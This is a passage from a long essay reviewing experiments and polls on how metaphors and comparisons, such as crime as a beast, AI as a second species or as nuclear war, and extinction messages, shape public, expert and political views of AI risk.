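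The psychologists had earlier asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to catch the beast, and to trace the virus and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed the same pattern, as expected if the metaphor works as an analogy. Merely seeing the words had no such effect. When people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, 64% and 65% respectively suggested enforcement. The metaphor affected which aspects of the problem people wanted to investigate when it came at the beginning of the report, but not when it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people understand the facts that follow.

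Few participants noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 3% of the students named it as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and most of the others chose the statistics.

Maas says that the wording in this study did not change what the majority preferred. That fits the figures above, but many people in the second experiment had simply asked for more police, and the psychologists had also asked what police officers were for. After the psychologists moved people who thought of the police as preventing crime into the reform group, the one-word change did alter the majority's preference, with 59% supporting enforcement when crime was called a beast and 37% when it was called a virus.

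The experiments had no neutral version, so they can't show whether the beast made people harsher, the virus made them more lenient, or both. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime a "problem". They also tested texts without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a beast and a virus and might have reinforced the metaphor. They ran four experiments, the first in the Netherlands and the others in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They made the last one larger because the others had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect.

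None of the four experiments found an effect of metaphor. In the largest, people scored 0 if their two favourite measures were both reforms and 2 if both were enforcement. The average was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a problem. Reading about crime did change people's preferences. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people read.

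Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with new data in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that American opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier work, and that the metaphors still influenced people once they accounted for the shift. Their point about up-to-date norms is reasonable. In a 2013 study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, for example, people chose from a list of measures, and the researchers counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement, which not everybody would. But an effect that depends on the year and on how researchers sort the answers is probably small, and it gives little reason to expect a single mention of the dodo to change many minds.

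### "Social progress" and "Pandora's box"

People's opinions about AI may be less settled than their opinions about crime, which could make them easier to shift. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of framing AI on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" frame, which said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both frames and a fourth read neither.

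The researchers also showed people either no picture, images for the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. They then asked whether people supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive).

| Text | Average support for AI |
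|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows, 0.17 standard deviations, was statistically significant. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had read about progress would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Neither frame differed reliably from no frame.

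The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they seemed to matter when combined with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning and saw the film robots. That gap is larger, but it compares the two most extreme of sixteen combinations, each with only about 120 people.

"Pandora's box" was the researchers' own label, which participants never saw. The text they read claimed that AI was dangerous without comparing it to anything, so the experiment tested the effect of a one-sentence warning rather than a comparison. The film robots were closer to a comparison, but people who saw them without a warning were not clearly more hostile to AI. The study also predates ChatGPT, and because the researchers asked for opinions immediately, nobody knows whether even the small difference lasted.

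### What the public compares AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked about 12,900 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. The participants were recruited through an online platform, roughly a thousand in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers removed some answers, including those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790. They then used software to group answers with similar meanings and merged the groups by hand into twenty.

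The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), an assistant and a robot (8% each), and a computer (7%). About 1% of people compared AI to a god, and 0.5% (57 people) compared it to a thief.

None of the twenty groups consists of weapons, and none presents people as the weaker species. Some of the "robot" answers mentioned the Terminator. Another 2% of answers described a living thing, such as a plant, that might grow beyond human control. A further 2% chose an animal, but usually one that people train, such as a dog, so humans were still in charge. About a tenth of the answers fitted no group, and some of these may have mentioned bombs. The question asked how AI works, which brings machinery to mind more readily than consequences for humanity, so the study doesn't show that the public rejects the nuclear comparison. It does suggest that few listeners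 would have thought of that comparison themselves.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI. Age, gender, race and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in people's trust. Adding the twenty metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding software's estimates of how warm, competent and human-like each metaphor made AI seem raised it to 21%. Together, these factors explained 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

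The researchers acknowledge that the metaphor may not be the cause of the trust. Somebody who already trusts ChatGPT is more likely to call it a friend. The researchers also asked people for a metaphor before asking about trust, so choosing one might have influenced the later answers.

During the study, people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Measured warmth rose by 41%, while measured competence fell by 8%. Data collection began in the month the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, so the public's metaphors became friendlier despite a year of prominent warnings. Many more people were using chatbots by the end, which may have influenced their metaphors more than anything they read about extinction.

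### Ten arguments for danger and one about music

The only study here that tested the second species argument by name is informal. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round, and published the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments were for existential risk. The eleventh, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, though the survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

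The first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main round, 65% of people kept their estimate after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. With 500 people, roughly 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fourteen.

AI Impacts describes how the arguments compared, in broad groups:

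| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Strongest | AI gives great power to people whose values others would find catastrophic; AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Middle | The second species argument; highly capable AI agents with the wrong goals; people hand their decisions to AI because it decides better |
| Weakest | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; AI intensifies harmful competition; AI will have large impacts; the control about music; expert opinion, which came last |

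Grace notes that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand were more effective than those about dangerous new agents. If that held up in a larger study, people who want to alarm the public would do better to talk about misuse than about gorillas. But each argument had only about 45 readers, too few to separate the top group of arguments from the middle one with any confidence. AI Impacts' version of the second species argument is also quite abstract. It refers to "other animal species" without telling the story of any of them, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to a vivid account of the dodo or the gorilla.

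The ratings of how compelling people found each argument are hard to interpret. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3, and the one about music ranked third. Perhaps some people found it convincing as an argument that AI will change music. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So someone who calls a comparison convincing may not have changed their mind, or may have changed it in the opposite direction.

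A reader of the post suggested why the appeal to expert opinion failed. The text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction. More than half of the participants had started with a higher estimate, so the figure may have pulled their estimates down. By the same reasoning, PauseAI's figure of 14% would be more persuasive than the median of 5%.

In the first round, each argument was followed by counterarguments. The second species argument, for example, was followed by the objection about elephants and beetles. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Among those who changed their estimates, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall.

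The researchers did not randomly assign people to read counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the result. People also read the counterarguments last, with no replies to them. A reader suggested adding a reply to each one to see whether the original argument would become persuasive again. Until somebody tests this, the result is a reason for caution about using a historical comparison in a debate, where the other side will point out the differences.

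Grace calls the survey small and scrappy and says that nobody checked it carefully for errors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought an earlier AI Impacts survey of experts leaned towards alarm, and points to the group's funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI. Such bias would presumably have made the arguments look stronger, but these results were unfavourable to them.

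### Experts and a lecture audience

Experts might be expected to respond more to a good argument, or to have heard it already. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. He gave each of them one of four short readings:

- "Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, on the danger of machines with the wrong goals;
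- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a dramatic forecast of the near future by a former OpenAI researcher;
- a news article from *Wired* about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction and served as the control.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

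Readers liked Russell's text best, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the four readings. Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too weak to show that the readings had caused it. Field suggests that experts have firm and coherent worldviews that new arguments do not easily change.

The study was too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, five times the gap that Bingaman and colleagues found in the general public. Asking the same people twice makes a study more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a gap that small. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI safety.

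The full versions of all three warnings use the history of the atomic bomb. Russell's begins with Szilard and the chain reaction, Joy's discusses Oppenheimer at length, and Aschenbrenner's anticipates a new Manhattan Project. Each also makes other arguments, so even a larger study with the same readings couldn't isolate the effect of the bomb comparison.

Field's more useful finding may be that the experts' existing beliefs formed two clusters, which he calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People in the second cluster tended to think of future AI as more like a species than a tool. The second species argument therefore assumes that AI will be like a species, which is half of what is in dispute, and it probably appeals most to people who already agree with it.

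He also found that people who knew the literature on AI safety were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That may be right, but people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, and about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who read about them as part of their job.

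A longer encounter with the arguments seems to change people's views more. At a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after it. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, since 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

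Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. Unlike in the AI Impacts survey, hearing counterarguments did not reverse the effect, perhaps because Soares could answer them.

The study had no control group, and people who come to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a cross-section of the public. Their median answer before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Kestin and Soares asked people how familiar they were with the subject only after an hour's discussion, which might have changed how expert they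 felt. Steen and colleagues found that simply reading about crime made people want more enforcement, so a fair test would need a second audience that heard a different talk about AI.

### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares AI to nuclear weapons, animals or an arms race and varies only that comparison. The literature Hatz reviewed on the nuclear comparison is about what scholars can learn from it, not how audiences react. The closest result on races comes from research on climate change. In 2017 Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau reported that Americans who read about a "war" on climate change saw more urgency, and were more willing to save energy, than those who read about a "race" against it. It is unclear whether people would respond to an AI "arms race" more as they did to the war or to the race.

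*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a good model for testing the effect of changing a metaphor. Researchers asked people for their views, gave them articles that described an AI system in either human-like or plain language, and asked again. They added a fifth group that read about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Without this check, a finding of no effect could just mean that the experiment was not sensitive enough.

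An experiment on the dodo could give randomly chosen groups one of these texts:

1. an explanation of how advanced AI might harm people without any hostility towards them;
2. the same explanation with a paragraph about the dodo;
3. the same explanation with a paragraph of equal length that adds detail but no comparison;
4. an article on an unrelated subject.

The difference between people's responses to the second and third texts would be the effect of the dodo comparison. The third text is necessary because a longer text might persuade people simply by being longer. Researchers could give further groups texts that replace the dodo with gorillas, the bomb or the printing press.

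Researchers would need about 540 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between "social progress" and "Pandora's box". They should also question everyone again a month later, and if a third didn't return, each group would have to start with about 810.

Researchers should measure more than readers' estimates of the risk. The dodo argument is meant to show that extinction doesn't require malice, so they should also ask readers whether an AI would have to hate people to wipe them out. Readers might learn this without becoming more worried, or the reverse. Researchers should also write several versions of each comparison, because a single paragraph about the dodo might succeed or fail on its wording alone.

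## How people rank AI against nuclear war, and what extinction messages do

Nobody has isolated the effect of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people judge the two dangers side by side and how they react to warnings of extinction. Psychologists have long researched how people perceive nuclear hazards because they wanted to know why the public feared them so much more than experts did.

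### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate hazards on scales such as how new a hazard was, whether people could see the harm coming and whether they could control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and in a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic showed that two dimensions captured most of the differences among 81 hazards rated on 18 scales. One is dread. A dread risk is a hazard that feels catastrophic, fatal and beyond people's control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists.

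Nuclear war scored near the top on dread but only in the middle on unfamiliarity. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both. Dread mattered more for people's overall judgement. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. In an earlier study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, who judged risk mostly by yearly deaths, put it 20th, below swimming and bicycles. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that dread and unfamiliarity predict average ratings much better than they predict any one person's fears.

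AI has most of the features of an unfamiliar hazard. It is new, its workings are hidden even from its developers, and experts disagree about what it will do. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI companies were building machines nobody could control. Afterward, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz asked specialists how people should weigh such a danger, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," said James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. His example was that people think flying is more dangerous than driving, when it is not. He added that people don't understand AI, which makes it unfamiliar, and don't feel in control of it, which is part of dread.

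Hammitt's observation explains why people might fear AI, but it can't show that they fear it too much, because AI has no accident record to compare with those of cars and planes. Zack Korman, whom Broad and Metz also interviewed, went further. Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape, said that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though their long-held beliefs could still be right.

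People have no AI disaster to remember. They tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use this to help explain why the public reacted so strongly to news of suicides linked to chatbots. They attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to engage more with information they can connect to their own experience. The film's viewers knew the photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions could still remember the bombed cities of the Second World War.

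This is plausible, but few of the film's American viewers had lived in a bombed city. They must have learned to picture the danger largely from schooling and photographs, so a hazard can apparently become vivid without personal experience.

### Polls that set AI beside nuclear war

In April 2023, a month before scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It weighted the answers of 2,444 people to match the population. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war, and only 4% chose AI. Climate change came second, and asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI.

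The position of asteroids is odd because, according to Broad and Metz, NASA puts the chance of an impact that would endanger humanity this century at essentially zero. People may have chosen asteroids because they had heard what happened to the dinosaurs and could picture how one would kill everyone. Party loyalty also affected the choices. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to name climate change, and about 6% of Republicans named AI, compared with 3% of Democrats.

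A question that allows only one answer shows which cause people think is most likely, but not how close the others are. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 9% chance will pick nuclear war, and so will someone who thinks AI is harmless. When the polling company YouGov asked people to rate each cause separately that spring, nuclear weapons again came first and AI again ranked below asteroids, but 44% called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely.

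On Slovic's account, people should want strict rules for an unfamiliar danger they cannot control. Consistent with this, Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Yet 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Worry was less closely linked to believing that AI might cause extinction than to believing that it would do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggests that a lost job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may think more about harms they could do something about.

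Later surveys also found that people express concern about AI when asked about it but rank other problems higher. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls since 2023 have expressed concern about losing control of AI. But in June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

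The 2023 ranking came before most Americans had used a chatbot and more than three years before the warnings and the AI agents' attacks of 2026, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of where people would rank AI today. The finding about distance is less dated because it comes from the form of the question, and people can rank a risk low and still be quite concerned about it.

### The yardstick in the question

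In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Of the 327 respondents who had published regularly in the field, 36% agreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

The word "plausibly" in this wording makes it easier to agree, since someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably call it plausible, but the comparison with nuclear war makes it harder, and some respondents commented that they would have accepted a less extreme one. So the 36% figure doesn't measure how many researchers expect a catastrophe or how many worry about one. It also isn't about extinction, because a catastrophe could be as bad as a nuclear war and leave many survivors. News reports nevertheless said that more than a third of researchers feared a "nuclear-level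 catastrophe". The figure is also less certain because the survey reached only about one in twenty of the researchers it was aimed at.

The public's answers change with the wording too. YouGov's question about extinction by AI had no time limit. When Rethink Priorities added one, 22% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within 10. Rethink Priorities also reworded a question about pausing some AI research. One of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. The new version referred to "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Support was 51%, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's polls, and opposition was slightly higher.

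The polls differed most on whether AI would do more good than harm. Only 9% of Americans said it would in a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, but 48% did in the Rethink Priorities poll three months later. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have led people to imagine hostile machines. It also offered fewer answers and surveyed about 800 people, so the description can't account for the whole gap.

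How much priority people appear to give extinction can depend on how the question is asked. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Opinions on extinction also varied more than on any other issue, which suggests that a fair number of people ranked it at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

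These questions were about extinction from any cause. Still, the signatories of the 2023 statement had asked for AI to be "a global priority", and most people seem willing to give preventing extinction in general that status, but they resist when they have to give up something else for it.

### Is extinction worse than most people dying?

Part of the reason may be that people don't think of extinction as a special kind of loss. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most of them to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all future generations from existing.

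In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this comparison to 1,251 British people and 855 Americans. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified "catastrophe" that killed 80% of people instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dying, and 100% dying. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two, and the researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups, chosen at random, read altered versions of the story.

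| Version | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if any survive, humanity goes on to a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The answers to the basic version make sense if people are counting deaths, because the first difference is 80% of the population and the second is 20%. The zebra version has the same percentages, but nearly twice as many people found the second difference worse. Schubert and colleagues expected this because they thought people feel less for individual zebras and so think more about the species. The British result for people who could no longer have children fits this explanation, since nobody dies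 in that version, but the American result did not differ reliably from the basic one.

People who hear about the dodo think of a kind of bird that no longer exists, and hardly of the individual birds that sailors clubbed, but when they hear about human extinction they think of people dying. A story about an animal might therefore help them see what is permanent about extinction. The study doesn't establish this, because none of its participants read about zebras and then judged human extinction. The same story might just as easily make human extinction feel remote.

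People already committed to reducing existential risk see it differently. The researchers recruited 71 people, mostly through effective altruism groups, who named it as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the follow-up question about the basic version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. So a campaigner who says "extinction" is often thinking of a lost future, while most of the audience is thinking of a very large number of deaths and would find a nuclear war that killed most of humanity almost as bad. RAND's finding that nuclear war would leave survivors is a serious objection to the comparison among specialists, but it may hardly affect how the comparison sounds to everyone else.

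Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of helping people understand the stakes of extinction better, to see whether they would then give preventing it a higher priority. They first found that people did not regard extinction as a remote possibility. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, a difference that could be due to chance. But the median American said the probability would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

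In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a threat to a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. They then required a median 9.5% chance of extinction before giving it top priority, compared with 20% among the others. Yet the two groups' preferences did not differ when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, with 568 people, some had 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training also left priorities unchanged, and people who had taken it put the chance of extinction at 5%, compared with 12% without it.

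The researchers suspect that people's priorities are fairly fixed, although a single short exercise is a weak test of that. If they are right, comparing AI to nuclear weapons could convince people that AI is dangerous without making them want to move money from hospitals to AI safety.

### Concern, support and action

Experiments on messages about extinction by AI give results that look contradictory at first. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain over three rounds in 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the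 *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first round and 0.25 in the third. That is a modest shift, but it came from reading a few sentences. People still thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two as about equal if they happened, which is strange given how different biased software is from the loss of humanity. Both ratings may have been close to the top of the scale. Or perhaps, like most of the people who read about the catastrophe that killed 80%, they weren't thinking of extinction as uniquely bad.

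A student at Oxford tested the effect of a message's tone in an experiment with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation. She wrote three articles explaining that powerful AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dwelt on the danger, one emphasised promising ways of reducing it, and one moved from fear to hope. Three groups each read one article, and a fourth read none. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest score, 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The same article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

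The results were different for support for a federal regulator. All three articles increased it, and the hopeful one had the highest average, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more inclined to believe that regulation would work. The student warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because each tone had only one article, any other difference between the texts could have caused the results. But the results fit research on public health campaigns. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages usually work, and work better when they tell people what they can do.

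By contrast, Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the least motivating of the six subjects they tested. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing which of four messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can give every message a high score.

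Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a familiar kind of catastrophe, had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest group, but still did better than messages about extinction. The paper's summary overstates the result by saying existential risk came last "across all demographics". Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

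The paper explains this partly by the theory that people avoid reminders of their own death. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and a replication project across many laboratories had already found little evidence of the main effect behind the theory. The other experiments don't fit the theory well either, because their readers accepted frightening messages about AI. A simpler explanation is that people see nothing practical they can do about extinction, while someone worried about a child using a chatbot can picture the law they want.

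Much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines, while the test of 18 messages compared extinction messages with messages on five other subjects and had no group that read nothing. An extinction message can therefore work better than no message and still rank last among the messages tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody signs a petition without a message, three people in a hundred sign after reading about extinction, and six sign after reading about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's design would show that the extinction message works, and the forced-choice test would rank it below the jobs message.

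The studies also measure different outcomes. Believing that AI could be catastrophic, wanting a regulator and being ready to write to a politician are separate, and a message may change one without affecting the others. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition during the survey, but no study here checked whether people did anything afterwards. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment that measured only concern. Some of its 1,794 participants read about harm to individual victims and others read statistics. Both increased concern, but reading about individual victims increased it more. Extinction by AI has no individual victims yet, which puts people campaigning about it at a disadvantage compared with those campaigning about chatbots and suicide.

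Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, so their advice to talk about jobs and children succeeds only if the resulting laws also cover that risk. They argue that public anger over, say, a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that these would also help against larger dangers. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that escapes control.

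### Does talk of extinction distract?

Many critics object to extinction messages even when they work. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, focusing on a speculative catastrophe takes attention away from people already harmed by biased or invasive systems.

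Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the objection out as an argument. It says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
- it helps companies to steer public discussion towards the future;
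- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

On this argument, these effects, if real, distract from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the evidence for most of them is thin. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes.

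This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has crowded everything else out, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect, since nobody knows how many bills on present harms California would have passed if extinction had never come up. The seven researchers accept that there will be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may be urgent for someone worried about discrimination but useless against a system that escapes control. One of the seven also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though their arguments don't depend on who makes them.

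Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction messages distract people from AI's present harms. In their second round, people who had read extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That result just missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The third round was larger, and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The rating was 0.11 points higher in that round, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. In the first round, extinction headlines had made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause present harms.

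Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least for the few minutes the experiments lasted. But committees have limited hearing time and foundations have limited budgets, whereas people can worry about one risk without worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The critics may therefore be wrong that talk of extinction distracts the public, but right that it distracts institutions.

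The closest thing to evidence on institutions is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, cited by Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald found that searches for AI ethics topics had held steady or grown as extinction became more prominent, and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving funding. This counts against a large diversion of attention or funding from present harms in the first year after ChatGPT. The analysis doesn't cover the period since, in which governments have set up AI safety institutes and begun to spend far more on AI safety.

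## Which comparisons reach lawmakers, and what happens then

Politicians and officials, who decide how much time and money governments give to a danger, also reason from history. Political scientists have studied this mostly in decisions about war, because archives record what leaders said to each other in private as well as what they said in public.

### Vietnam as another Munich or another Korea

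While President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam, he wrote himself a note that began, "To give in = another Munich." He meant the 1938 conference at which the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Johnson's generation had concluded from it that giving in to a dictator leads to a bigger war later. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not Munich, but Johnson sent the troops.

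In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain the decisions of 1965. He argues that the three comparisons that mattered most were Munich, the Korean War and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French army in 1954. In *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021), he explains that such comparisons suggest to a leader in a crisis how much is at stake, whether acting is morally right, what to do and how likely it is to work.

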